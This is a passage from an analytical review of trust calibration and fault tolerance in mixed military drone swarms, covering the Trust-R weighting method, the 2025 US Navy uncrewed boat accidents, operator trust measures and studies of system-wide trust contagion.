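Raising F protects against more faults but also lets the filter discard evidence from larger minorities. With F = 2, the eleven-drone swarm could ignore both relays on any quantity that only relays measure well. At least F+1 members of a type must agree before some of their evidence is sure to pass the filter. A second thermal camera would meet this requirement when F = 1, though, like a spare relay, it helps most if it doesn't share the first one's defects.

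One remedy is to check the specialist's report with another kind of sensor. An ordinary camera may not see the vehicle, but it might pick out tyre tracks leading under the netting, and a strike drone's seeker might detect the vehicle's heat at closer range. Checking takes time and battery power, and may reveal to the enemy what the drones have found. A failed check may also mean little, because the second sensor may be unable to detect the target. If both drones get their own positions from the same relay, an error in that data can make them agree on the wrong location for the vehicle.

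Another remedy is to weight each report by how reliable the sensor is for the question at hand. Suppose a thermal camera reports a hidden vehicle 90% of the time when one is there and 5% of the time when none is. For an ordinary camera, the figures are 10% and 5%. Before any camera reports, the chance of a vehicle is 20%. The thermal camera then reports a vehicle and the four ordinary cameras report nothing.

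The thermal report multiplies the odds of a vehicle by 0.90 / 0.05 = 18. Each ordinary camera that detects nothing multiplies them by 0.90 / 0.95, or about 0.95, because it would probably miss a vehicle even if one were there. If the errors are independent, the probability of a vehicle rises to 78%, so the thermal report should outweigh the four ordinary cameras.

But the calculation assumes that the thermal camera works. If there is a 10% chance that it has jammed and reports a vehicle everywhere, the probability falls to 56%. These rates are invented. In practice someone would have to measure them for each sensor, target and type of weather, and again after a software update. Old weights could be worse than none, because the swarm would keep favouring a sensor after it had become less reliable.

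A heavy weight also makes a broken specialist more dangerous. If the other four drones give the fifth half of the total weight, they turn 45 degrees at the first step instead of 18. This helps if the fifth has found the vehicle, but they would turn just as fast if its compass were stuck.

### Weighting neighbours by trust: Trust-R

A designer can also base the weights on how much people trust each robot, though some systems let the members score one another instead. In *Trust-Aware Emergency Response for A Resilient Human-Swarm Cooperative System*, Pang and Liu (2020) tested a method based on human trust, called Trust-R, on a simulated drone swarm. They compared it with the plain averaging rule, applied to the drones' velocities.

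In Trust-R, an operator watches the swarm and rates each robot's performance, for example as low, medium or high. The ratings become trust levels, and the trust levels of two neighbours determine the quality of the link between them. At close range this quality is

f = η · (gᵢ + gⱼ) / 2

Here gᵢ and gⱼ are the two trust levels, from 0 to 1, and η is a further discount for links that involve faulty robots. Each robot then averages its neighbours' velocities with its own, weighting each neighbour by link quality, which falls with distance and reaches zero at the edge of communication range.

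Pang and Liu describe this as the W-MSR algorithm, but their equations give a weighted average that discards no extreme values, so the stuck drone in the heading example still influences the others. Pang and Liu's companion paper recommends settings that give a link between a trusted and a failed robot a fifth of the quality of a link between two trusted ones. With those weights, the four healthy drones turn 4.3 degrees at the first step instead of 18, and pass 45 degrees at the fifteenth step instead of the fourth. They would still end up at 90 degrees if the stuck drone stayed in range. Trust-R therefore slows the spread of an error, and stops it only when the faulty robot falls far enough behind or something else corrects the course. In the simulation, leader drones also steered towards the target.

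The experiment used six quadcopters in a simulated area 50 metres square. One had a degraded motor that pushed it sideways and capped its speed at 40% or 70%. The swarm flew from one inspection site to the next in one task, and was diverted by new orders to a car accident in the other. Pang and Liu ran each task at both levels of damage, with and without Trust-R, giving eight conditions. They paid 50 people on Amazon's MTurk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to watch videos of the flights and rate their trust from 1 (complete distrust) to 5 (complete trust).

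| Task | Control rule | Mean trust (1–5) | Planned heading | Actual heading | Distance from target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next inspection site | Plain averaging | 1.94 | 43° | 3° | 20.6 m |
| Next inspection site | Trust-R | 3.83 | 43° | 46° | 2.0 m |
| Diversion to accident | Plain averaging | 2.18 | 0° | −19° | 9.8 m |
| Diversion to accident | Trust-R | 4.08 | 0° | −4° | 3.2 m |

The swarm flew much closer to its plan with Trust-R, and people trusted it more, as one would hope of reasonably calibrated observers. But this is limited evidence about operators, because the viewers did not command the swarms and lost nothing if they trusted the wrong one. All six drones were of one kind, the fault was always in a motor, and Trust-R was compared only with plain averaging, which has no defence against faults. The companion paper extends the set-up to one or two faulty drones out of six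 and also reports that trust recovered, again in simulation.

Obtaining the trust levels is a harder problem. Pang and Liu took them from an earlier user study, so the experiment mainly shows what the swarm can do once it has suitable ratings. The viewers' answers suggest that getting those ratings in flight would be difficult. In the first task, 51% of viewers found the group of neighbours that contained the faulty drone, but only 11% picked out the drone itself. Yet viewers rated the faulty drone as fairly easy to identify, at 3.75 out of 5 on average. An operator who gave a low rating to a healthy neighbour would reduce that drone's influence on the swarm.

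The ratings also wouldn't solve the problem of the lone specialist. An operator who didn't know about the thermal camera would see one drone pull away from the other four and might well mark it down. Even when the operator marks down the right drone, the repair can hide the lost capacity. A swarm that flies straight with one bad motor deserves more trust for the current flight than one that veers off course, but it has one fewer sound drone than it appears to have.

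### The US Navy's boat tests of 2025

In the simulations above, the designers knew which robot was faulty and how. The source of a fault is seldom so clear in real tests, particularly when different companies supply the parts. In 2025 the US Navy had several accidents during tests of uncrewed boats off California. The tests supported Replicator, a Pentagon programme to acquire thousands of air and sea drones and the software to control them. BlackSea Technologies built a small boat called the Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC), and Saronic built a competitor, the Corsair. L3Harris and Anduril supplied autonomy software. A boat could therefore have one company's hull and another company's software, with an interface between them.

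The first failure came in May. The Navy was trying to launch 30 boats when the boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report by Shelby Holliday and colleagues that Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* quotes. Crews towed them to shore overnight, finishing at nine in the morning. The boats were running Anduril's Lattice software. Four sailors wrote in a follow-up report that company representatives had misguided the military, and warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone corrected the configuration. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely.

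The accounts differ over how many boats failed. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* reports that more than a dozen were idled. According to Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, Anduril said that several boats had to be towed because of a software fault, and that the fault was fixed before testing resumed. The company also complained that the press reports lacked context and covered a tiny fraction of its tests. But if this was the same event, as it appears to be, Anduril accepts that software was to blame. The accounts don't describe a fault spreading from boat to boat. More likely, a common cause stopped many boats at once, and a filter such as W-MSR would not help against that. The failure could spread afterwards, because each drifting boat became a hazard to the others.

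The second accident happened on 23 June, as support boats towed drone boats out of a marina. One drone accelerated and capsized the boat towing it, throwing the captain into the water. He was not seriously hurt. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* reports the Navy's preliminary finding that the drone had received "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on". The Navy would not say whether a person sent the command or a technical malfunction caused it.

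Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* gives a fuller account, in a passage reproduced in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026). The drone boat was a GARC running L3Harris software. According to Manson, a safety investigation found that an operator on the dock had accidentally sent a message that disabled the lock on autonomous mode. In that mode, the boat had to keep 80 metres away from every other object. It sped off while still tied to the towboat and swerved across the towboat's bow, and the captain had no way to take control.

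The accident is a good example of tracing because the links are known up to a point. A mistaken message removed the lock, autonomous mode came on, and the distance rule made the drone boat try to get away from the vessel it was tied to. The rule is sensible in open water, but the boat presumably couldn't satisfy it on a towline. Testing the distance rule or the engine alone would probably have found nothing wrong. However, Manson writes that the drone later turned back and advanced on the towboat for reasons that remain unclear.

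The third accident, in July, is the most relevant here because one drone's failure led to a collision with another. Reuters first reported it in a story that Dawn carried as *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025). One boat stalled during a test. While officials tried to fix a software glitch, another boat hit the stalled boat's starboard side, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water. One boat was Saronic's and the other was BlackSea's. *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025), from The Maritime Executive, describes footage of a grey boat adrift and a black one approaching at high speed.

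A software fault seems to have stopped the first boat. Why the second boat failed to avoid it matters more for a mixed fleet, but is unclear from the Reuters report. The first boat may have stopped broadcasting its position, or the second boat's software may not have used the broadcast. The second boat's sensors may also have missed the stationary hull. People ashore knew about the stall because they were working on it, but they may have had no quick way to stop a boat from another maker.

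A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that the June and July accidents both came from a combination of software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. This points to the interface between the two systems more than to the hulls or engines, but it rests on one anonymous source. The Navy, Saronic and BlackSea declined to comment on the accidents, and the Pentagon did not answer questions about their cause. Manson's account of the June accident supports the claim of human error and shows how the system let a single message defeat a safety lock. L3Harris replied that the operator did not work for the company and that its software had shown it could control a mix of craft from different manufacturers, but both statements could be true even if the interface was unsafe.

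The Navy stopped the June activity for a safety review. Manson reports that the boats later gained a physical button to block accidental commands and a prominent display of their current mode, and that rival companies were to start sharing safety lessons. Two of Reuters' sources said that after the July collision, the Defense Innovation Unit, which had acquired technology for the tests, indefinitely paused a contract with L3Harris worth close to $20 million. Reuters did not report whose software was running on either boat, so the pause doesn't establish that L3Harris caused the collision. The company said it stood behind its product's safety.

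The Navy also reorganised how it buys uncrewed systems in late 2025. The Maritime Executive's *GAO* links the change to an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, which finished its classified report in March 2025, before any of the three accidents.

In July 2026, the Navy confirmed that the GARC had taken part in live-fire training (Barrett, 2026, *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise*). That September, Saronic was one of three companies that won contracts for ten medium-sized uncrewed vessels each. *US Navy taps 3 firms to build MUSVs for around $40M* (Military Times, 2026) reports that before the award, the Navy tested at sea whether the candidates could understand their surroundings, manoeuvre without an operator and stay out for long periods. A vessel could pass these tests without showing how it responds when another company's boat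 stalls in front of it.

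## Measuring whether operators rely on the swarm to the right degree

Assessing trust calibration requires estimating how reliable the swarm is and measuring what the operator believes about it and does with its recommendations. Researchers measure the operator's side with questionnaires, ratings during the mission, records of behaviour, and physiological signals. The results often disagree, partly because each method measures something slightly different.

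| Measure | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire after a mission | Beliefs about the system, in some detail | Changes during the mission, and what the operator did |
| Rating during a mission | Rises and falls in trust | The reasons for them, and changes the operator forgets to enter |
| Accepting, checking, overriding | Reliance itself | Whether it came from trust, overload or self-confidence |
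| Eye movements, heart rate, brain activity | Continuous reactions, without questions | Whether the cause was trust, surprise or effort |

### Questionnaires and in-mission ratings

Two well-known questionnaires measure trust in automation. The checklist that Jian and colleagues published in 2000 has 12 items about trust and distrust. The Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST), which Wojton and colleagues published in 2020, has nine items and separates how well people understand a system from how well they think it performs. That distinction is useful for swarms because an operator may know that the group usually finds vehicles but be unable to predict what it will do after losing a relay.

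However, both questionnaires refer only to "the system". An operator who gives one set of answers for scouts, strike drones and relays merges three judgements that researchers cannot recover from the score. Completing the 12-item checklist once for each type would take 36 answers, or 132 if the operator completed it for each of eleven drones.

Researchers also tend to give operators questionnaires between missions or at the end, when trust may already have changed. *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments* (Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues, 2023) therefore introduces a rating for use during a mission. The screen shows a score from 1 (no trust) to 5 (total trust), and the operator presses a key to raise, keep or lower it.

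They tested it on 28 people in a simulated search for tornado survivors. Each person directed four identical drones in two missions and eight in two others, while the system suggested flight paths. The suggestions alternated between good and poor every three minutes. Good ones led a drone with supplies to someone who needed them, and poor ones could lead it out of the search area or through smoke. People could accept or reject suggestions unread, or open them before deciding.

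People were more likely to accept suggestions unread when they had reported higher trust. The relationship was statistically significant but based on few cases. Of 841 sets of suggestions, people opened 81%, accepted only 23 unread and rejected 96 unread. The analysis also treated the responses as independent, although they all came from the same 28 people. Trust ratings had no meaningful correlation with success at the task, and they did not predict behaviour in a separate experiment with a degraded swarm.

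Scielzo and Lin (2025), in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, used the same rating in an F-16 simulator. Their 28 participants, half of them military pilots, each directed four uncrewed aircraft against air defences. Software combined the aircraft's sensor data into a confidence score for each contact, which could be a real target or a decoy. The average rating was 3.82 in missions where the scores were accurate at first and 2.37 where they were inaccurate at first. The ratings correlated at 0.59 with an adapted version of an established trust questionnaire.

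In two of the four missions, accuracy changed after the third of five contacts. Average trust in these missions did not differ significantly from average trust in missions that began with the same accuracy and kept it. Scielzo and Lin conclude that first impressions anchored trust. A mission average is weak evidence for this, because it mixes ratings from before and after the change. Hartzler and colleagues have more direct evidence, because their participants rejected more good suggestions in missions that had opened with poor ones. An operator anchored in this way would be slow to notice that a swarm had recovered or got worse.

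In their results section, Scielzo and Lin report no significant relationship between the in-mission rating and performance, but in their discussion they claim that the two were related. The questionnaire did correlate with performance, at 0.41. CAE USA, which employs both authors, funded the study, so an independent test of the rating would be valuable.

In-mission ratings are also harder to collect for a mixed swarm. In the tornado study, people often ignored the on-screen prompt until a researcher reminded them. The F-16 study's prompt started blinking after 45 seconds. If operators had to rate each of three drone types every 45 seconds, they would face a prompt every 15 seconds on average. If they had to rate each of eleven drones separately, they would face one about every four seconds.

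### Behaviour and signals from the body

Records of behaviour can reveal judgements that people don't report. Only 15 of the 28 people in the tornado study reported noticing that the quality of the suggestions varied. The others still accepted good suggestions more often than poor ones after opening them.

But reliance depends on more than trust, as Lee and See pointed out. An operator with eight reports waiting may accept them all because there is no time to read them. Hartzler and colleagues treat opening a suggestion as a sign of moderately low trust, but note that what the person does next depends on what they have read. A useful record therefore includes whether the operator checked a recommendation, how long they had, and what else they were doing. Trials also need to include some wrong recommendations, because otherwise an operator who accepts everything without looking will seem perfectly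 calibrated.

Measuring physiological signals would avoid interrupting the operator, but the equipment can be expensive and obtrusive, and the signals are hard to interpret. In the F-16 study, the simulator's metal shell interfered with the wrist sensors, and only the pilots' heart data were usable. Messages told the pilots whether they had judged a contact correctly, and Scielzo and Lin compared heart rate within 30 seconds of these messages with heart rate during the rest of the mission. The difference was statistically significant but only about 0.07 of a standard deviation, and Scielzo and Lin call the result preliminary. A pilot's heart rate may also change because they have just learned that they attacked a decoy, regardless of how much they trust the machine.

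In a mixed swarm, heart rate also can't show which drone caused the reaction. Eye tracking could at least record which drone's symbol the operator was looking at, but people may watch a drone because they doubt it or because it is doing something important.

### What a wrong acceptance costs

An assessor with a record of operators' behaviour still has to decide what counts as good reliance. Suppose a swarm makes 100 recommendations and 80 are right. Operator A accepts 78 of the right ones and 16 of the wrong ones. Operator B is more cautious and accepts 60 right ones and 4 wrong ones. In the last column of the table, accepting a wrong recommendation is assumed to be five times as bad as rejecting a right one.

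| Operator | Right ones accepted | Right ones rejected | Wrong ones accepted | Wrong ones rejected | Correct decisions | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 78 | 2 | 16 | 4 | 82 | 82 |
| B | 60 | 20 | 4 | 16 | 76 | 40 |
| Accepts everything | 80 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 80 | 100 |
| Rejects everything | 0 | 80 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 80 |

A decides correctly more often, but A's mistakes do about twice as much harm as B's, and slightly more than those of someone who always ignores the swarm. B is also better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones, accepting 75% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones, compared with 97.5% and 80% for A.

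A is better if a wrong acceptance counts less than 1.5 times as much as a wrong rejection, and B is better if it counts more. If the swarm is looking for survivors, rejecting a correct report could be worse than accepting a false one. With the weights reversed, so that a wrong rejection counts five times as much as a wrong acceptance, A's total is 26 and B's is 104. The assessor should therefore set the weights for the particular task before the trial, so that nobody can choose them afterwards to suit the result.

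The scoring also has to include a penalty for checking. If a check always gave the right answer and carried 0.3 times the penalty of a wrong rejection, the operator could check all 100 recommendations for a total penalty of 30, which is less than the penalty for B's mistakes. In a fast attack, the delay might make the penalty for each check much larger.

### Two errors that cancel out

Measuring reliance across a whole mixed swarm can hide miscalibrated trust in each type of drone. Suppose the scouts as a group and the strike drones as a group each make 100 recommendations. The scouts are right 95% of the time and the strike drones 65%, so the swarm's overall accuracy is 80%. An operator who accepts 80% of the recommendations from each group matches that overall accuracy, but relies on the scouts 15 percentage points too little and on the strike drones 15 points too much.

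The overall comparison can also change even if the operator's behavior stays the same. If the scouts made 150 of the 200 recommendations, the swarm would be right 87.5% of the time. The same operator, still accepting 80% from each type, would appear to rely too little on the swarm.

Matching each acceptance rate to each type's reliability would expose the two errors, but it wouldn't necessarily produce good decisions. Suppose the operator can't tell right from wrong within a type, and a wrong acceptance again costs five times a wrong rejection. With 100 recommendations from each type, the expected costs are:

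- 192 if the operator accepts 80% from each type at random
- 165 if they accept 95% from the scouts and 65% from the strike drones
- 90 if they accept everything from the scouts and nothing from the strike drones

With these penalties for error, accepting a recommendation is worthwhile only if it has more than a five in six chance of being right. The scouts' recommendations are above that threshold and the strike drones' are below it. A gap between the operator's acceptance rate and the drones' reliability is therefore a useful warning, but the assessor also has to look at which recommendations the operator accepted and how serious the mistakes were.

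Measuring reliance separately for each type takes more data. If an operator accepts about 80% of a type's recommendations, an assessor needs roughly 28 recommendations to estimate that rate with a margin of error of 15 percentage points at the usual 95% level. In the tornado study, each participant saw about 30 sets of suggestions in 48 minutes of flying. At that pace, an assessor would need more than two hours for three types and about eight hours for eleven individual drones. The operator's trust, and probably the swarm's composition, would have to stay the same throughout.

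### CaTE and the Army's soldier study

The US Department of Defense has tried to develop standard measures. In 2023, its research and engineering office and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute launched the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE). GovCIO Media's *DOD is Standing Up a Pilot Center to Help Assess AI Trustworthiness* describes the center as a pilot. According to Carnegie Mellon's *SEI and DOD Center to Ensure Trustworthiness in AI Systems*, no established standards existed for testing and measuring calibrated trust in AI systems.

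An Army laboratory did the part of this work that concerned armed robots. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the laboratory gathered data from 114 soldiers in six events, using armed four-legged ground robots, drones and other equipment.

| Event | Soldiers | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Table-top exercise | 13 | Planned attacks without robots, then with 4 armed ground robots and 5 drones, then with 8 and 10 |
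| Drone demonstration | 10 | Watched live drops from four drone systems, handled them and heard explanations of failures |
| Virtual environment | 26 | Used an armed drone and an armed ground robot in simulation |
| Force-on-force exercises | 18 | Trained with systems from different makers and used them in mock battles over three weeks |
| Engineering integration event | 23 | Used sensors, weapons, vehicles and radios on a common network |
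| Live-fire event | 24 | Dropped training rounds from drones (18 soldiers) or used an armed ground robot (6 soldiers) |

This fieldwork is far closer to military use than the simulator studies. Researchers spent a month with soldiers before, during and after the mock battles, and attached audio recorders and body cameras to the soldiers' equipment. Eleven members of one platoon answered trust questionnaires before training, after training, and after missions at platoon and company level. Repeated questionnaires like these could show how trust changes with experience.

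The live-fire event should have been particularly informative. The researchers put the 18 drone users into three groups, which used the drone with different levels of success, so that trust could be compared with performance. The event ended when all three drones were broken. The ground robot also malfunctioned, and only four of its six users aligned its weapon and completed a round of practice. Mezzacappa and colleagues call the broken drones an important data point on soldiers' trust. They are evidence of the drones' trustworthiness, but the paper doesn't report how far the soldiers' trust fell.

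The laboratory also wrote its own questionnaire, because the existing ones came mostly from research on civilians or on young military personnel with little operational experience. The questionnaire compared the machine with a "battle buddy" at tasks such as staying concealed, providing covering fire and avoiding harm to friendly troops. To find out what it measured, the researchers applied factor analysis to answers from the virtual environment, the force-on-force exercises and the engineering event. Factor analysis looks for groups of questions whose answers rise and fall together.

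Mezzacappa and colleagues extracted four factors. Three were fairly easy to interpret: whether the device worked and followed the mission plan, whether it was negligent or dangerous, and how it compared with a soldier. The fourth contained positive questions about trust that were negatively related to the factor. The researchers conclude that this version may not be a clear measure of trust, and suspect that some questions were confusing or combined two questions in one. A question such as "Is the drone accurate and safe?" would have the second problem, because a soldier might answer yes to one half and no to the other. The sample was also small for this kind of analysis, with at most 67 soldiers across the three events.

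The paper is an overview of methods and gives no trust scores, so it doesn't establish whether soldiers trusted these weapons too much or too little. Data collection and analysis were still under way in 2025, and no later results appear to be public. *CaTE guidebook publication details and scope* (2026) also lists an April 2025 guidebook from the centre on developing and testing lethal autonomous weapons that use machine learning. The centre's current status is unclear.

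*Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (Peck, March 2026) reported that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit wanted a system that could compare people alone, AI alone and the two together, including under stress and with degraded networks. This would measure whether the combination helps, without having to define trust. But the result would still depend on the score used. In the example of 100 recommendations, operator A would pass on correct decisions, with 82 against the swarm's own 80, and B would fail, although B would pass easily on cost.

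### Estimating trust with a model

If frequent questions distract operators, software might estimate their trust from other data. *TIP* (2023), which proposes a model for teams of several people and several robots, calls research on such teams extremely limited. Most of the earlier models it reviews cover one person and one robot. Some of them represent trust with a beta distribution, whose average is

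trust = α / (α + β)

In a simple version, each success the operator sees adds 1 to α and each failure adds 1 to β. If both start at 1, a scout with 18 successes and 2 failures gets a trust score of 19/22, or 0.86. A replacement scout that the operator has never used gets 0.5. *TIP* draws on reputation systems in online commerce, where a buyer can learn about a seller from other people's dealings. Similarly, an operator might form an opinion of the replacement scout from a colleague who has flown it.

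Another approach estimates trust from people's choices. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) uses a hidden Markov model, in which trust is an unobserved state that changes from step to step and affects what the person does. People could let a robot make a delivery by itself or control it manually. Their estimated trust changed with the robot's performance and with its response to a failure, which could be an apology, promise, explanation or denial. The researchers fitted the model to participants' data, compared its estimates with the trust participants reported, and concluded that the hidden state could be interpreted as trust.

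An operator's decision to take over from a delivery robot is fairly easy to interpret. Approval of a plan for a whole swarm is harder to interpret, because the operator may trust all the drones or may trust the scouts enough to overlook doubts about the strike drones. To distinguish these cases, a model would need data on choices that concern each type of drone separately.

Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, modelled trust in a group of robots directly. Their 51 participants supervised a simulated ring of robots searching for 30 survivors. A wider ring searched faster but was less likely to confirm what it found, and the supervisor chose the width. Participants reported changes in their trust in steps of five percentage points. The model predicts the next level of trust from the present one:

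T(k+1) = A · T(k) + B · P(k) + G

P is the group's recent rate of finding survivors compared with a longer-term rate, and A, B and G are constants fitted to the data. The constants take one set of values when P is negative and another when it is zero or positive, so trust can fall faster than it rises. Williams and colleagues fitted the model to each person's first full session and tested it on the second.

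They sorted participants into three groups. About 59% gained and lost trust at roughly the same rate, 33% lost it faster than they gained it, and 8% gained it faster than they lost it. Models for these groups had smaller maximum errors than a single model for everyone. But that comparison favours small groups, because the worst error among the 8%, or about four people, is likely to be smaller than the worst among all participants. The constants are also hard to interpret. For the group that lost trust faster, B is negative, so better performance lowers predicted trust as long as P doesn't change sign.

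Other evidence suggests caution about numerical predictions. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (2025), a case study of trust during real flights, found that models based on lists of trust factors helped explain what people did but could not predict trust measures in detail.

Williams and colleagues hope eventually to use their estimates to guide a supervisor's trust towards an appropriate level. Their model has one trust value and one performance value for the whole formation. A system that compared only such overall values would not correct the operator who accepts 80% of recommendations from both scouts and strike drones.

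## Separating trust in one member from trust in the rest

In what psychologists call system-wide trust, a person judges several devices as a unit, so an error by one lowers trust in all of them. In component-specific trust, the person judges each device by its own record. An operator who accepts the same share of recommendations from scout and strike drones, even though the scouts are far more accurate, is showing system-wide trust. When an unreliable device lowers trust in reliable ones, researchers call this a pull-down effect or contagion, and most of them regard it as a mistake.

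The labels "component-specific" and "system-wide" trust are rather coarse. Suppose a scout misreads several trucks, and the operator's trust in it falls from 90 to 50 on a 100-point scale while their trust in the other scouts falls from 90 to 80. Lopez, Watkins and Pak (2022) point out in *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* that any contamination between components counts as system-wide trust. This operator therefore gets the same label as one whose trust in every scout drops to 50. A more informative measure is the fall in trust in the other scouts divided by the fall in trust in the scout that erred. Here it is 10/40, or 0.25, on a scale where 0 is purely component-specific trust and 1 is purely system-wide trust.

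### Two, four and eight gauges

The earliest experiments found that people trusted each component separately. In the early 1990s, Lee and Moray used a simulated pasteurisation plant with three subsystems. According to Lopez and colleagues, when one subsystem failed, people kept their trust in the other two.

In Keller and Rice's *System-wide versus component-specific trust using multiple aids* (2009, though later papers often date it to 2010), participants flew a simulated uncrewed aircraft while watching two gauges for system failures. They could agree with or ignore advice from automated aids, which were 100%, 85% or 75% reliable, depending on the condition. An unreliable aid lowered trust in the reliable one beside it, according to Rice, Winter and colleagues in *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (2016). They also note that the earlier study's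 sample was small and came from one university, and that the unreliable aid made up half the system.

The last point matters because people may have averaged the aids' reliability. If one aid is right 75% of the time and the other is always right, the average is 87.5%, so someone who applied it to both would underrate the perfect aid by 12.5 percentage points. If one aid is right 70% of the time and the rest are perfect, someone who averaged would underrate the perfect ones by 7.5 points in a group of four and by less than 4 points in a group of eight. If averaging were the whole explanation, the pull-down effect should shrink as the group grows.

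Rice and Geels (2010) increased the number of gauges to four, with three perfect aids and one imperfect one. They also removed the second task so that people could concentrate on the gauges, but people still showed system-wide trust. Geels, Rice and colleagues (2011), in *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, again used four gauges, with aids that were either 70% or 100% reliable. Information and feedback about the aids improved people's overall performance, but how often they agreed with each aid still followed a largely system-wide pattern.

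The next experiment, reported in *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice, 2013), had eight gauges, each with its own aid. One aid was 70% reliable and the other seven were 100% reliable. The faulty aid either gave false alarms or missed real failures. The experiment measured compliance, which meant acting when an aid raised an alarm, and reliance, which here had the narrower meaning of leaving things alone while the aid was silent. Both kinds of error spread distrust to the seven perfect aids, but false alarms spread more of it on both measures. Geels-Blair, Rice and Schwark's journal article, *Using System-Wide Trust Theory to Reveal the Contagion Effects* (2013), appears to cover the same experiment.

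If this carries over to drones, a scout that reports vehicles in empty fields will damage trust in the other scouts more than a scout that overlooks missile launchers will, even though overlooking a launcher may be the worse fault. The difference could be larger in real operations, because an operator who sends a strike drone to an empty field finds out that the report was wrong, but may never hear about a launcher that nobody reported.

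These studies are less independent than their number suggests, because Rice was an author of all of them and they all used gauges. Rice and colleagues later tried to broaden the evidence with two online surveys, which asked 94 people to imagine a flight on which the oxygen masks dropped by mistake and 120 people to imagine a hire car with a faulty low-fuel light. Respondents trusted both the failed device and other equipment, such as the autopilot or the brakes, less than people who read the same story without the failure. Those who felt more negative about failing automation lost more trust in the other devices, and this feeling explained about a fifth of the variation in each survey. Rice and colleagues conclude that system-wide trust is robust and widespread. But their respondents had no other information about the aircraft or the car, and a broken warning light may be a sign of poor maintenance.

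### Making the members look or sound different

*Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration* (Shaw, 2022) describes an experiment by Tyler Shaw's group at George Mason University in which 161 students each supervised four simulated drones. The drones flew to their targets by themselves, and software labelled each target as enemy or friendly. Students could accept the label without checking it or first look at a photograph for up to 2.5 seconds. For some students, all four drones' labels were always correct, and for the others, one drone's labels were correct only 70% of the time. In half the conditions, students also received the accuracy rates in advance and feedback after every response.

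Without the performance information, students who had an inaccurate aircraft gave all four roughly the same trust ratings. With it, their ratings came closer to each aircraft's actual reliability, but Shaw found that their performance did not improve. Walliser, de Visser and Shaw (2016) report worse results from what seems to be the same experiment in *Application of a System-Wide Trust Strategy when Supervising Multiple Autonomous Agents*. When one aircraft was inaccurate and students had the performance information, they identified targets less accurately, checked more photographs and spent longer on them. They also rated the other three aircraft as less trustworthy, although these were always right.

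The two accounts are compatible. Information can help people rate the bad aircraft below the good ones and still leave the good ones with lower ratings than they would have had in a faultless group. The equal ratings from students without information are harder to interpret. Students may have known which aircraft was at fault and blamed all four anyway, or some may not have known, because a student who accepted every label without checking it would never have seen an error.

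Making aircraft look different did not lead people to trust them separately in an experiment by Kluck and colleagues (2018), which Lopez and colleagues describe. Half the participants had four similar-looking aircraft, and the other half had four that differed in colour, wing shape and size. Trust ratings and behaviour followed a system-wide pattern in both conditions. Lopez and colleagues suggest that participants noticed the differences but still thought of all the aircraft as drones. That may have been reasonable, because colour and wing shape had nothing to do with how well an aircraft identified targets.

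Lopez and colleagues varied the voices instead. They had 82 students use a simulated smart-home app to adjust the lights in four rooms, either by hand or through a voice assistant. One group had a single assistant for all the rooms, and the other had a different assistant, with its own name and voice, for each room. In the first block of trials, the automation worked perfectly in every room. In the second, it was only 60% reliable in one room.

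With one voice, trust changed for all four rooms, while with four voices it fell only for the unreliable room. But both groups reduced their use of the automation only in the unreliable room, so the single-voice group reported less specific trust than their behaviour implied. Lee and See's distinction between trust and reliance matters here because a researcher with only the questionnaire would have concluded that the voices changed how people used the system. The stakes were also very low, and people who tolerate a badly lit dining room may react differently when a drone misidentifies a target.

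### Thirteen fighter pilots

Joseph Lyons of the US Air Force Research Laboratory and his colleagues tested whether the pull-down effect would appear in a more realistic task with experienced operators (*Is the Pull-Down Effect Overstated?*, 2024). Thirteen experienced fighter pilots, some retired, each flew six scenarios in an immersive cockpit simulator with four uncrewed aircraft (Dolan, *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*, 2024). In four of the scenarios, one of the uncrewed aircraft made an error.

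Mator and Piper's *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems* describes the design of an experiment that was still collecting data. Each scenario had four aircraft, either all of one type, called SNAKE or LION, or two of each. The error was an aircraft lagging behind in the formation before correcting itself. The pilot had 20 seconds to report it, after which an air battle manager pointed it out over the headset. At the end of each scenario, the pilot chose one of the four aircraft to strike a ground target, then rated trust and workload on seven-point scales.

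The pilots' trust in the reliable aircraft did not fall significantly when another aircraft erred, and mixing the types made no detectable difference. Pilots reported a higher workload for the aircraft that erred. Lyons told Dolan that the study found no evidence that a bad experience with one machine worsens people's views of similar ones, but stressed that the sample was small and the result needed replication.

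As a rough calculation for 13 pilots, suppose that one aircraft's error changes their trust in the others by different amounts, with a standard deviation of one point on the seven-point scale. The 95% margin of error for the average change is then about 0.6 points, so an observed average of zero would be compatible with a real fall of half a point. On these assumptions, a study of this size would detect a real fall of one point about nine times in ten, but a fall of half a point only about four times in ten. Detecting the smaller fall 80% of the time would take about 34 pilots. Each pilot had 24 aircraft to judge, four in each of six scenarios, which makes each pilot's average steadier but doesn't increase the number of pilots.

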